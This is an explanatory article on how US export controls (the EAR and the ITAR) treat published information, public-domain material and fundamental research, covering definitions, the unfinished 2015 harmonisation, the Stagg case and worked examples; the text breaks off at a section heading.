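# Published information, the public domain and fundamental research in US export control law

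## What do US export controls cover, and why do they leave published knowledge out?

United States export controls are federal rules on what people may send, carry or disclose to foreign countries and foreign nationals. They cover goods such as machine tools, microchips and missiles. They also cover knowledge, because a set of drawings can help a foreign weapons programme more than one finished part. Anyone who wants to pass controlled knowledge abroad may need a government licence, as may someone selling a controlled machine. But most knowledge that is already public falls outside the rules, so people can generally send a textbook, a journal article or a patent to a foreign reader without asking the export control agencies for permission.

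### Two sets of rules

Most of this law is in two sets of regulations. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods, "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses, and some military items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to a BIS summary, the act directs the President to control exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It also directs the President to control US persons' activities related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services.

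The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of sensitive items, the Commerce Control List, but the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) extend well beyond it. Under *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, almost everything located in the United States and almost everything of US origin, wherever it is, is "subject to the EAR". Items subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99. Being subject to the EAR means only that BIS has jurisdiction. Under *Part 732*, a step-by-step guide within the regulations, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. A US-made desk lamp, for example, is subject to the EAR but can go to most of the world without a licence.

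The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other military items. The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), a State Department office, runs them under the Arms Export Control Act and keeps the US Munitions List. The ITAR set a stricter default for military know-how, requiring exporters to have a licence unless a provision of the ITAR lifts the requirement. They also control services. An American who trains foreigners to build, repair or use a defence article is providing a "defence service" under the definitions that the Department of State (2022) regrouped. BIS mostly does not control services, apart from help with weapons proliferation and work on items involved in a violation.

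The two regimes use different terms for controlled knowledge. The EAR term is "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The ITAR term is "technical data". *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, defines this as information required to design, make, operate, repair, test or modify a defence article. The definition covers blueprints, photographs, plans and instructions. It also covers certain classified information, software directly related to defence articles, and anything under an invention secrecy order, a government order forbidding an inventor to disclose an invention. It excludes basic marketing information about what a weapon is for.

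The vocabularies differ mostly because the two regimes developed separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a rule meant to bring the regimes closer together, explains that they developed over decades under different statutes, without much coordination between the agencies. They often use different words for the same thing, and sometimes a word they share has a different meaning in each. A researcher who has learned one set of rules therefore cannot assume that the other works the same way.

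### How information gets exported

Physical goods must cross a border to be exported. Information can be exported by emailing it abroad or by sharing it with a foreign person in the United States.

Both regimes treat sending or taking a controlled item out of the country, in any manner, as an export. Emailing controlled drawings to a supplier in Korea is an export, and so is carrying them abroad on a laptop. Conversation counts too, because the ITAR licence requirement in eCFR's *Part 125—Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* applies to oral, visual and documentary disclosure, whether in person, by telephone or electronically.

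US export controls also cover the "deemed export", the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's country. For example, explaining a controlled coating process to an Indian colleague in Ohio requires a licence if sending the same technology to India would require one. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways a deemed export can happen. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose.

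The two regimes determine a person's country differently. BIS looks to the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the State Department considers every citizenship the person has ever held, plus any current permanent residency. A former Iranian citizen who has become Canadian is therefore treated as Canadian under the EAR but as both Canadian and Iranian under the ITAR, which can determine whether that person may join a university laboratory's project.

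Not all access to technology counts as a release. BIS explained in its 2016 rule that an inspection must actually reveal the technology, so a brief look at a machine is not necessarily enough, and neither is theoretical access to a file that nobody opens. The EAR's deemed-export rule covers a program's human-readable source code but not its machine-readable object code. BIS also does not treat sending or storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if the technology is protected by end-to-end encryption that meets BIS's standards and is not deliberately stored in one of a listed group of countries.

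### Outside the rules, or inside them with permission

An exclusion puts information outside the regulations, while a licence exception lets an exporter make a regulated transfer without applying for a licence, under certain conditions. The difference is large in practice, for example on a business trip.

An engineer at a US defence contractor flies to a conference in Germany with two files on her laptop. One is a journal article on engine cooling, published last year. The other is her employer's unpublished design for the cooling system of a military engine. The article is in the public domain, so the ITAR do not apply to it, whatever her destination, and she can give copies to anyone she meets. The design is technical data. She may still be able to take it without a licence, because the ITAR include an "exemption" (their term for a licence exception) for staff travelling abroad. To qualify,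 she must work directly for a US person and not for a foreign subsidiary, she must protect the file, for example with encryption or passwords, and only US persons or authorised foreign persons may use it. The exemption does not cover travel to countries on the State Department's list of proscribed destinations.

The EAR work the same way. BIS tells exporters to determine first whether an item is subject to the EAR. If the item and the exporter's activity both fall outside the EAR, the exporter does not need to consult the rest of the regulations. Exporters consider licence exceptions much later, after finding that a licence requirement applies. These exceptions generally do not override embargoes, bans on certain end uses or orders that bar dealings with a named party.

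Section 734.3(b)(3) of the EAR lists the exclusions for information and software. The four most important have counterparts in the ITAR, but none matches exactly.

| Kind of knowledge | EAR exclusion | ITAR counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Unclassified technology or software available to the public without restrictions on passing it on (734.7) | "Public domain": published information available by one of eight listed routes (120.34) |
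| Fundamental research | Technology or software from research that the researchers intend, and are free, to publish (734.8) | One of the eight public-domain routes, for research at accredited US institutions of higher learning |
| Education | Instruction in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory (734.3(b)(3)(iii)) | General principles commonly taught in schools, colleges and universities (120.33) |
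| Patents | Contents of patents and open patent applications (734.10) | Patents available at any patent office, another of the eight routes |

The remaining EAR exclusions are narrower. They cover non-proprietary system descriptions, certain telemetry data and some work on technical standards.

These exclusions do not cover physical goods. Two commenters on the 2016 rule asked BIS to exclude commodities that come out of fundamental research. BIS refused because, it said, the policy behind the exclusion applies only to technology and software. A university group can publish everything about a new sensor but may still need a licence to send the sensor to a collaborator abroad.

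Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* warns researchers that sanctions, sponsors' contracts and confidentiality duties can still apply to material that export controls exclude. Under the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also regulates what US persons do to support weapons proliferation, and its guide tells them to check that prohibition before exporting publicly available technology. The restriction is on the assistance itself, and BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) describes it as applying even where no item subject to the EAR is involved. For example, an American who uses library books to coach a foreign missile programme may need a licence for the coaching, even though the books themselves are not controlled.

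### The "is informed" letter

Export control lists take time to amend, so when BIS wants to move faster it can write to a company to say that it now needs a licence for a particular transfer. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024), a law firm's summary of BIS guidance, describes letters that add licence requirements for specific items going to specific recipients or destinations, or for specific activities of US persons. The letters are confidential, and BIS may send one before it issues a formal rule. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending 'Is-Informed' Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), they can cover items that were not controlled when the letter was sent. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one to restrict foreign nationals' access to two models from the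 AI company Anthropic.

Such a letter can newly restrict only items that, like the desk lamp, are already subject to the EAR but do not otherwise need a licence. The end-use and end-user controls behind the letters, introduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.1 General provisions*, restrict exports of "items subject to the EAR". Part 734 describes items that are not subject to the EAR as "outside the regulatory jurisdiction of the EAR". Under that text, a letter could not impose a licence requirement on an ordinary published article.

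BIS can notify a company that certain foreign-made products are subject to the EAR because US technology or equipment was used to make them. Such a notice concerns jurisdiction as well as licensing. BIS can also write to US persons about their own activities, even when no controlled item is involved. Neither power turns published information into a controlled item, so when a letter concerns technology or software, it can matter a great deal whether that material was already published.

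### Why leave public knowledge out?

The most practical reason is that controls on public knowledge would not work. Once an article is in libraries and on open websites, a foreign weapons designer can read it without dealing with an American exporter. A licence requirement would burden an American professor who emails a copy but barely hinder the designer. Controls imposed by the United States alone would be even less effective. BIS noted in 2016 that its definition of "published" was substantially the same as the wording used by the four multilateral export control groups to which the United States belongs, so people in other member countries could usually still send the article without a licence.

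Another argument for the exclusions is that science depends on openness. Researchers check and extend each other's results, and many American laboratories have members from a dozen countries. Without the exclusions, every seminar on a controlled subject would raise a deemed-export question about each foreign student attending. The federal government accepted much of this argument in NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive on fundamental research. Universities guard the resulting exclusions closely. In 2015, BIS proposed rewording the teaching exclusion without intending to change its scope. Twenty-seven commenters objected that the new wording, which referred to "general" principles "commonly taught", might leave out advanced or novel courses. BIS agreed that the text could be read that way and returned to the old wording.

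The last reason is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to require a licence for speech, which includes explaining how something works. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that the exclusion for published material codifies First Amendment values, as does a similar protection for "informational materials" in sanctions law. Traces of the same idea appear elsewhere in the EAR, which also exclude printed books, newspapers, maps, sheet music and children's picture books.

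Futility is a good argument for not controlling information that is already published. But it doesn't support letting someone publish a dangerous method for the first time, because a control might still work before publication. The case for allowing first publication has to rest on openness and free speech.

The standing objection to the exclusions is that some of the most dangerous knowledge is also publishable. Under the general test, information is "published" if it is unclassified and open to the public without restrictions, regardless of how much harm it could do. Commenters raised versions of this concern with BIS before the 2016 rule. One called publication by internet posting a "loophole", because the website might be obscure and the definition set no minimum time for the material to stay up. Another warned of "the risk of intentional abuse". A third observed that the draft definition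 seemed to let a person remove technology from control simply by releasing it. In response, BIS confirmed that technology or software published in the way the definition describes is not subject to the EAR.

The control on US persons who assist weapons programmes answers only part of the objection, because it does not cover a foreign reader who can follow the paper unaided. BIS keeps only particular items under the EAR after publication, namely certain encryption software and computer files ready to run on a machine that makes a gun or its frame or receiver.

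## When is information "published" or in the "public domain"?

Like the EAR term "published", the ITAR term "public domain" concerns whether information has reached the public, not whether its copyright has expired. The EAR have a general test followed by examples, while the ITAR have a closed list of eight routes by which information can reach the public. An article in a printed journal qualifies under both, but a web page or a talk in another country can be published under the EAR without being in the public domain under the ITAR.

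### The EAR test

The current wording of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* requires the technology or software to be unclassified, available to the public and free of restrictions on passing it on.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that "unclassified" means information the government has not classified under Executive Order 13526, the presidential order on national security information. A company that stamps "confidential" on a drawing has not classified it in this sense, although a drawing the company keeps to itself will still not be available to the public. Exporters also "classify" a product when they work out which entry on the Commerce Control List covers it, so the design of a controlled laser can have a classification on that list and still be unclassified.

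Availability does not depend on how many people read the material, so a posting on an obscure website can count. One commenter on BIS's 2015 proposal noted that the definition did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed, adding only that other laws and regulations deal with such cases. It is therefore unclear whether a stolen design becomes "published" when the thief uploads it. Read literally, the definition could cover the upload, because the test is whether the public can get the material, not who posted it.

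The element about restrictions covers only limits on sharing the information itself. According to BIS, copyright and ordinary property rights in the physical copy are not relevant restrictions. A subscriber may have no right to reprint a journal article, and a library borrower must return the book, but both can explain the method to anyone they like. A non-disclosure agreement is a relevant restriction because it stops readers from sharing the information. If a manufacturer gives a manual only to customers who promise to keep it secret, the manual is not published, however many customers there are.

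An older version of the definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software*, also mentioned price. It covered books and periodicals that were free or cost no more than their reproduction and distribution. The present text has no such limit. BIS described its 2016 definition as simpler but no different in scope, which is defensible because the price limit was part of an example, not the general test. The change still helps publishers of expensive trade journals, who no longer have to argue that the limit was only an example.

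### Five examples, including unpublished manuscripts

After the general test, section 734.7(a) gives five examples of ways to make information public. The words "such as" introduce them, so other ways can also count.

Subscriptions qualify if any individual who wants one can get one. Libraries and other collections qualify if they are open to the public, whether their documents are paper or digital. The older text named university libraries separately and the new text does not, so commenters asked whether they were still covered. BIS answered that university libraries are open to the public.

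Release at a conference, seminar or trade show in any country qualifies if distribution is unlimited and the interested public can generally attend. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)*, a definition for its researchers, describes this as release at an open conference "anywhere".

The broadest example is public dissemination "in any form", which expressly includes posting on internet sites available to the public. The author does not need a publisher, an editor or permission from BIS. Posting a file on a company intranet or a site open only to approved users would not be enough.

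The remaining example covers material not yet published. It applies when an author submits a manuscript, presentation, dataset, formula, image or algorithm, intending it to become public if accepted. The recipients can be co-authors, editors and reviewers at journals, magazines and newspapers, organisers of open conferences, or researchers conducting fundamental research. Co-authors, editors and reviewers may be in the United States or abroad. BIS added the researchers between its 2015 proposal and the final rule.

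Without this provision, peer review would be a problem, because a journal might send a paper to a referee in another country months before publication, while the technology in it was still unpublished. BIS had addressed this before it rewrote the definition. In official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), BIS said that an author did not need a licence to send a paper to a foreign journal's editors for review, because the author intended the paper to be published if the editors liked it. BIS warned in another entry that the answer would change if an employer or sponsor had restricted publication.

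Under the current wording, a submission qualifies based on the author's intention at the time, so a later rejection should not turn it into an unlicensed export. But the recipient must also be the kind of person the example covers. An engineer who emails a controlled design to a foreign supplier cannot rely on this example merely because she hopes to write an article about it one day.

### The ITAR's eight routes

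The ITAR definition is in section 120.34. Information must be published and generally accessible or available to the public, and it must have become so by one of the routes below. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), the rule that gave the section its present number, lists them in this order:

1. sales at newsstands and bookstores;
2. subscriptions that any individual can buy;
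3. second-class mailing privileges granted by the US government;
4. libraries that are open to the public, or from which the public can obtain documents;
5. patents available at any patent office;
6. unlimited distribution at an open conference, seminar, trade show or similar event in the United States;
7. public release in any form, after approval by the responsible US government department or agency;
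8. fundamental research at accredited US institutions of higher learning.

No phrase like "such as" introduces the list, so a new medium does not qualify merely because it resembles a listed one. Parts of the list are also dated. It begins with newsstands and does not mention the internet. It also refers to "second-class" mail, an old postal category for newspapers and magazines.

A web page might still qualify through the ITAR's approved-release route, which covers release "in any form" but requires government approval. The EAR use almost the same words for public dissemination, including that it need not be in published form, but they list internet posting instead of requiring approval.

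The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* defines the term more generously, counting websites that the public can reach without access controls alongside books, periodicals and patents. That may fairly describe how people now publish, but the regulation does not list such websites. A researcher with military technical data would be taking a risk by relying on the university's summary alone.

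The conference and research routes are limited to the United States, while the bookshop, subscription, library and patent routes are not. As written, the list can therefore include a book on sale in Paris but not a lecture given there. The limit does little to keep information from foreigners, since a French engineer can attend an open conference in Chicago.

The ITAR list also has no counterpart to the EAR's example for manuscripts. A draft sent to a foreign referee is not yet on sale, in a library or available by subscription, so the list does not cover it unless the draft qualifies as fundamental research or the government has approved its public release.

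The definition also does not contain the word "unclassified", and it refers to "information" without mentioning software, although the ITAR's definition of technical data includes some software. State proposed to fix both gaps in 2015.

### A harmonisation that only one agency finished

On 3 June 2015 BIS and the State Department proposed rules that would have given the two regimes nearly the same definition. The proposals were part of the President's Export Control Reform initiative, whose ultimate aims included a single control list and a common set of regulations. Many companies deal with both agencies, especially since the government moved many military items from the ITAR to the EAR, and common terms would make it easier for them to comply.

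In *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), the State Department called its existing definition, which listed forms of publication, "unnecessarily limiting in scope" and not flexible enough for changing media. It wanted to identify what the listed forms had in common so that it would not have to name every current and future one.

The result was close to the EAR text. Unclassified information and software would be in the public domain once someone had made them available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. The examples included public websites, open conferences inside or outside the United States, and manuscripts sent to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers. Fundamental research and patents would have moved to other sections. Like BIS, State did not consider copyright a relevant restriction.

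State's draft had one major addition, a paragraph that would have kept technical data out of the public domain if someone released it without US government authorisation. State described the authorisation requirement as "not new". Thirty commenters objected to it in letters to BIS, although BIS's own proposal contained no such requirement. BIS replied that their concerns were about the ITAR.

BIS published its final rule on 3 June 2016, exactly a year after the proposals, and it took effect on 1 September. State issued new definitions of "export", "reexport", "release" and "retransfer" at the same time, but put off "public domain", "technical data" and fundamental research. According to the BIS rule, State expected to cover those in a separate proposal.

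More than ten years later, the old definition of public domain is still in place. In 2016 it was in section 120.11 of the ITAR (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 120.11 Public domain*, 2016), and a reorganisation moved it to section 120.34 with effect from 6 September 2022. The only wording change State listed was a capital G in "U.S. Government". State used the reorganisation to adopt definitions of "development" and "production" from its 2015 proposal and to answer the comments it had received on them seven years earlier, but it did neither for "public domain".

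No later rule appears to have changed the text either. In *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2023), which completed the reorganisation, the State Department made small amendments to three other sections and declined to consider substantive revisions. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) amended the Munitions List and a part of the ITAR that does not contain the definitions. CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34*, a copy of the section checked in February 2026, has the same eight routes. CM Trade Law describes two further ITAR rules, issued on 18 September 2026, on underwater vehicles and the policy of denying licences for certain countries.

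State does not seem to be in a hurry to revise its definition of "public domain". *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes* (Stagg, 2025) covers ten rules that State planned for the following year, none described as a revision of that term. One was a final definition of "defence service", which State had proposed to redefine in 2011, 2013, 2015 and 2024.

A newer State Department review might address the definition of public domain. The department invited comments until 30 November 2026 on the Munitions List "and Related Definitions and License Exemptions". PolicyRisk's *State Department Offers Slimmer Paperwork for Arms Deals* summarises the review and mentions a clearer list, the removal of some items and new licence exemptions, but not that definition.

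The ITAR cover weapons and the EAR mostly do not, which is a reason to keep the ITAR stricter. BIS accepted in 2016 that different concerns could justify different rules, as long as the agencies made the differences clear. But the present ITAR list is hard to defend on that ground. Its reference to second-class mail, for example, does nothing for national security. State itself thought the list too limiting, and its 2015 draft would have modernised the definition while keeping a requirement for government approval.

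### One paper under both regimes

In the examples below, an American engineer has written an unclassified paper on a new way to cool turbine blades. The EAR apply if the paper contains controlled technology for a civil engine, and the ITAR apply if it contains technical data for a military engine. Her employer is happy for her to publish, no contract forbids it, and the work does not qualify as fundamental research. Each example treats one route as the only way the paper has reached the public.

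The ITAR outcomes here follow the wording of the eight routes. In 2015 the State Department said that technical data needs government authorisation before its first release by any route, which would make each route harder to use.

If the papers appear in a journal sold by subscription, the civil paper is published under the EAR once the journal is available to any subscriber. The EAR's exclusion for published information already covered it when the researcher submitted it, even if the editor and referees were abroad. The military paper enters the public domain through subscription when it appears in print, but no similar exclusion covers sending its draft to a foreign editor.

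Posting the civil paper on her own website publishes it, provided that anyone can open the page. If she adds a password and gives it only to a few colleagues, the paper no longer counts as available to the public under the EAR. For the military paper, a personal website is not among the listed routes, so she needs the government's approval for public release. In 2015 State went further, describing an unauthorised internet posting of technical data as a violation even if the author has no specific knowledge that a foreigner will read it.

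**At a conference in Paris**, the civil talk is published if the conference is open to the interested public and places no limits on distribution. Sending the slides to the organisers beforehand is also covered. An invitation-only workshop would not meet the test anywhere. The military talk does not qualify under the ITAR's conference route, which covers only conferences in the United States. It would qualify at an open conference in Chicago. If the responsible agency approved the paper for public release, she could present it in either city, because the approved-release route has no geographic limit.

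If the engineer submits the work for a doctorate and the university library shelves the thesis, the civil thesis is published, because BIS regards university libraries as open to the public. BIS's view does not bind State, but the ITAR's library route includes libraries "from which the public can obtain documents", so a library that keeps visitors out but supplies copies on request could still qualify. The same words arguably cover a library's online thesis collection. A thesis that the university withholds for two years at a sponsor's request is not available under either regime until that period ends.

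The order of events can change these results. Once the military paper is on sale in a journal, its contents are in the public domain, and as far as the ITAR's listed routes are concerned, the engineer can present them in Paris or put them on her website. She still has to be careful when taking audience questions, because the journal's publication does not cover any details she adds that were not in the article, such as a temperature limit or a manufacturing step.

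| What she does with the paper | EAR (civil engine) | ITAR (military engine), going by the listed routes |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the draft to a foreign journal editor | Treated as published, if she intends it to become public on acceptance | Not in the public domain without approval for public release |
| Sells it through a journal | Published | Public domain once the journal is available to subscribers |
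| Posts it on an open personal website | Published | Public domain only after government approval |
| Presents it at an open conference in Paris | Published | Public domain only after government approval; an open conference in the United States would qualify |
| Places it in a university library as a thesis | Published | Public domain if the library is open to the public or the public can obtain copies from it |

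## Is permission needed before publishing, and can control return afterwards?

An author does not need permission from BIS to publish unclassified technology, and publishing it takes it out of the EAR. The State Department, however, says that an author needs government authorisation before first releasing technical data under the ITAR, and that an unauthorised release does not end control. A federal appeals court rejected part of this view in 2020 but did not decide what happens to material that is only on the internet.

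### Publishing as a way out of the EAR

A company may need a licence to email a customer in India an unclassified design for a laser on the Commerce Control List, but it does not need one to post the design on a website that anyone can read. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept this rule in 2016 despite the objection that it creates a loophole.

Most companies have a good reason not to use the loophole, because posting a design also gives it to competitors. That reason does not apply to someone who wants the design to spread, such as a campaigner. If that person owns the design and has not promised to keep it secret, the EAR do little to stop them from posting it.

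Publication does not excuse an earlier export. If the company emails the unpublished design to India on Sunday and posts it on Monday, any licence requirement still applies to Sunday's email.

### State's 2015 proposal

Paragraph (b) of the State Department's 2015 draft would have made government approval a condition of public-domain status. Technical data or software would have needed authorisation from one of these:

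1. the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls;
2. the Defense Department's Office of Security Review;
3. the relevant US government contracting body, if it had authority to allow the release;
4. another US government official with that authority.

Paragraph (b) applied whether or not the government had paid for the work, so a private inventor would have needed approval just as a defence contractor would. The State Department said that fundamental research results, general principles taught in schools and information in patents would not need approval, because none of these would be technical data.

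The draft also covered anyone, American or foreign, who passed on what others had posted. They would violate the ITAR by exporting or republishing technical data if they knew that its original release was unauthorised, but not otherwise. State could give them that knowledge by notifying them. For example, a blogger could lawfully repost a missile drawing in March, receive a notice from State in April and violate the ITAR by posting it again in May.

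The proposal rested on the view that publication is a form of export, since foreigners can read whatever the public can. The Defense Department reasoned similarly about certain unclassified data in its proposed rule *Withholding of Unclassified Technical Data and Technology from Public Disclosure*, which equated public disclosure with "uncontrolled foreign access". State had already applied this view to gun files that the company Defense Distributed put online.

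The export lawyer Clif Burns mocked the authorisation requirement in *Once Upon a Time in a Public Domain Far, Far Away* (Export Law Blog, 2015). Burns pointed out that someone who finds a picture of a fighter jet online has no way of knowing whether an official approved it, or even which officials could have. Burns also asked whether "knowledge" would include failing to investigate. The draft also had no time limit, so defence companies might have to check everything they had ever posted.

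Burns expected State to adopt the definition, but it never did. The question remained open because State maintained that the ITAR already contained the requirement.

### Was the requirement already there?

The wording of the present definition, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, counts against State's position. One of its eight routes, section 120.34(a)(7), covers public release in any form "after approval by the cognizant U.S. Government department or agency". None of the other seven mentions approval. If every route required approval, there would be little reason to mention it in only one.

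Section 125.4(b)(13), in eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, also suggests that agency approval is an alternative to the bookshop and library routes rather than an extra condition on them. It exempts technical data from licensing once the responsible agency has approved it for unlimited distribution, even if nobody ever publishes it. Unlike the other exemptions in § 125.4(b), it also applies to proscribed destinations.

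State has a better argument that doesn't depend on the definition of public domain. Until a book is on sale, any unpublished technical data in it still counts as technical data. Disclosing that data to a foreign person requires a licence or an exemption, and bookshops sell to foreigners. On this reading, the author needs authorisation for the first release because it is an export. This could make the first sale a violation, but it doesn't support State's other claim, that the contents stay under control once the book is in shops and libraries.

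An older version of the ITAR, which the Defense Department reprinted in its own rules, let people export unclassified technical data without a licence if it was in published form (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). But a footnote to the word "published" referred to the "burden for obtaining appropriate U.S. Government approval" for publishing technical data (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), so the ITAR did once address prior approval expressly. The law firm Stagg P.C. argued in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2017) that the requirement had since been repealed. The footnote does not appear in the present definition, which makes it harder to argue that the requirement restates current text.

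The government had not always described the law as it did in 2015. According to Export Law Blog, State took a very different position on "public domain" in the 1990s litigation over Daniel Bernstein's encryption code. In the later prosecution of the engineer Chi Mak, though, the government asked the trial court to exclude evidence that Mak's papers had been presented at public conferences. Export Law Blog objected that at least two of the three documents at issue came from seminars open to the public, which are one of the listed routes into the public domain.

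### What *Stagg* decided

Stagg P.C., which specialises in export controls, wanted to give talks and publish free training materials about the ITAR. It planned to use examples of technical data that were available in bookshops and libraries but that the government had never approved for release. One talk was scheduled for 9 February 2016 at the New York City Bar Association, according to the first district court ruling in the case, *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Department of State* (2016). The firm said that State's 2015 statement exposed it to prosecution.

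The district court refused a preliminary injunction in 2016. The firm had asked for protection that would also cover unpublished private technical data, and it would not describe the material it wanted to use. The judge therefore assumed the worst case, that the firm would repackage leaked data on highly sensitive defence systems. On appeal, the government confirmed that it read the existing ITAR as the firm feared. Although State had not adopted paragraph (b), its lawyers were defending much the same rule in court.

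Judge Leval (2020), in *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State*, rejected that reading for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Under the ITAR, information is in the public domain if it is published and generally available through a listed route, and the text does not also require prior authorisation. The court found this unambiguous, so it did not defer to State's contrary interpretation.

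The decision covers only the republication of material from bookshops and libraries, because the firm's complaint was limited to that. The court did not decide whether the first person to put technical data on sale needs a licence. It also declined to consider material from the internet, which the firm had raised in later declarations but not in its complaint.

Because Stagg P.C. was free to carry out the plans in its complaint, the court dismissed the firm's constitutional challenge, including its claim of prior restraint, as moot. The government can no longer enforce the licence requirement against the firm for those activities. Other publishers can cite the court's reasoning, but they do not have the same protection from enforcement.

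Katherine Polk Failla, the district judge who later heard the case, accepted in 2019 that a library can exist online but, as Courthouse News reported, did not accept that everything on the internet is a library. The appeals court vacated her judgment, so her view is at most a guide to how another judge might read the library route.

### Compilations of public facts

Stagg P.C. also planned to "aggregate and modify" public information. The State Department had said in 2013 that people could seldom combine public data for application to a defence article without using proprietary information or creating a data set that was not itself in the public domain.

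The court disagreed about simple compilations. Information keeps its public-domain status when it appears next to other public information. Superficial changes, such as a new typeface or the omission of irrelevant text, do not affect that status either. But if someone changes the technical content, the new version is no longer in the public domain and needs a licence. Leval found the firm's references to "modification" too vague to show that it planned such changes.

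Suppose an engineer collects five published papers on heat-resistant coatings. She can reprint them in one booklet. But if she uses them to work out a new coating for a particular missile, with temperatures and thicknesses that are not in any of the papers, she has created new technical data.

The case is harder when an expert adds no new facts but selects and orders published ones into instructions for the missile. The government told the court that aggregation can create technical data if the compiler has the expertise to apply the material to a defence article and is compiling it for that purpose. The court did not need to decide this, because Stagg P.C. only wanted to teach people about the rules. State's position makes some practical sense, since choosing the right five facts from thousands can take most of the effort. But it makes a document's status depend on who compiled it and why,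 which the public-domain definition does not mention.

The EAR definition does not mention compilations, but its wording supports the same distinction between old facts and new ones. New material matters less under the EAR if the author intends to publish it, because an unclassified compilation on an open website counts as published.

### A file online from Monday to Friday

An engineer posts an unclassified file of her own drawings and manufacturing instructions on an open website without asking the government. The file is not encryption software or a ready-to-run gun file, and it did not come from fundamental research. A thousand people copy it before she deletes it four days later. The next day, one of them wants to email it to a friend in Brazil.

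If the file is for a civil component, the engineer did not need a licence to publish it on Monday, and deleting it on Friday probably does not change its published status. Under eCFR's *Published*, technology is published when it "has been made available to the public", with no minimum period and no requirement that it stay available. The engineer and the person who copied the file can therefore both send it to Brazil under the EAR.

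This is less certain if the file was up for ten minutes and nobody copied it, because BIS could argue that it never reached the public. The text still supports the engineer's position, but she would be wise to keep evidence that the page was open to everyone.

BIS could also amend the definition. Its special rules for encryption software and gun files show that it can keep a category of material under the EAR even after it is published. But a new rule would not retrieve the thousand copies, and people abroad could keep sharing them regardless.

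**If the file is for a military component**, the State Department would treat Monday's posting as a violation. An ordinary website is not a listed route into the public domain, so the file remained technical data all week. Deleting it may prevent more copies but does not undo the violation.

On the text of the ITAR, a copier who emails the file to Brazil makes an unlicensed export. State's 2015 draft would have protected a copier who did not know that approval was missing, but State never adopted that protection either. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation, for which the maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Leval noted that the civil penalty provision does not mention the exporter's state of mind, but he did not decide whether an innocent exporter could have to pay.

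If a magazine prints the drawings on Wednesday and bookshops sell it, its contents are in the public domain under the reasoning in *Stagg*, regardless of who approved them. The copier can send those drawings to Brazil on Saturday, although the engineer could still face a penalty for Monday's posting.

Even so, the ITAR definition may be less permanent than the EAR one. It is written in the present tense, covering information "which is published and which is generally accessible". If every shop and library withdrew the magazine, State could argue that the drawings were no longer in the public domain. That question did not arise in *Stagg*.

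### Leaks, theft and classified documents

State's position is strongest when the person who posts the file had no right to it. If any release were enough to end control, a thief could free a weapon design by breaking the law. Government lawyers also argued in *Stagg* that republication increases the danger, for example when someone takes data from an obscure journal and puts it on the internet. Failla shared the concern about leaks, noting, according to Courthouse News, that the firm's arguments could let anyone republish any unclassified technical data leaked online.

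Current law treats leaks unevenly. Stolen unclassified ITAR data posted on an ordinary website remains technical data, at least under the text of the regulations. If a publisher puts the same data in a book, *Stagg* suggests that later readers can republish it. Under the EAR, a thief's upload may be enough on its own to free the technology from control. Other laws can punish the thief, but they do not make the technology subject to the EAR again.

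Under the EAR, only unclassified technology can be "published", so a newspaper that prints a classified design does not bring the design within the exclusion.

The ITAR's exclusion for public-domain information, in eCFR's *Technical data*, is not limited to unclassified material. Read literally, the exclusion could end ITAR control of a classified missile drawing once a newspaper published it. The older ITAR exemption avoided this problem by covering only unclassified technical data. The gap matters less than it seems, because a leak does not declassify a document and the criminal laws on classified information still apply.

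### Limits that survive publication

People can still need permission for what they do with published information. BIS's controls on helping weapons programmes survive publication, as do sanctions.

The ITAR's controls on defence services raise the same issue, but the State Department has changed its position on how far they should extend. Its 2013 draft would have excluded assistance that used only public information. In 2015 it proposed to control help with developing a weapon, or with using it beyond basic operation, whether or not the helper used technical data. The department said that developing a weapon inherently advances another country's military capacity, even if the information is public.

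The 2015 draft would have covered help with repair, production and testing only if the helper already knew US technical data on that weapon. A mechanic who had learned about a foreign army's tank entirely from library books could have helped repair it without a licence, but would have needed one to train the army in combat tactics with it. For the governments of proscribed countries, the draft would have controlled even the repair work.

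## Where did the fundamental research exclusion come from, and is it still US policy?

The exclusion for fundamental research grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s over whether open American science was helping the Soviet military. President Reagan largely settled it in 1985 with NSDD-189, a directive that keeps federally funded fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classifies it or a statute restricts it. This rule is still US policy on research results. More recent restrictions, including several from 2026, mostly limit whom funded researchers may work with.

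### Pressure on scientific conferences

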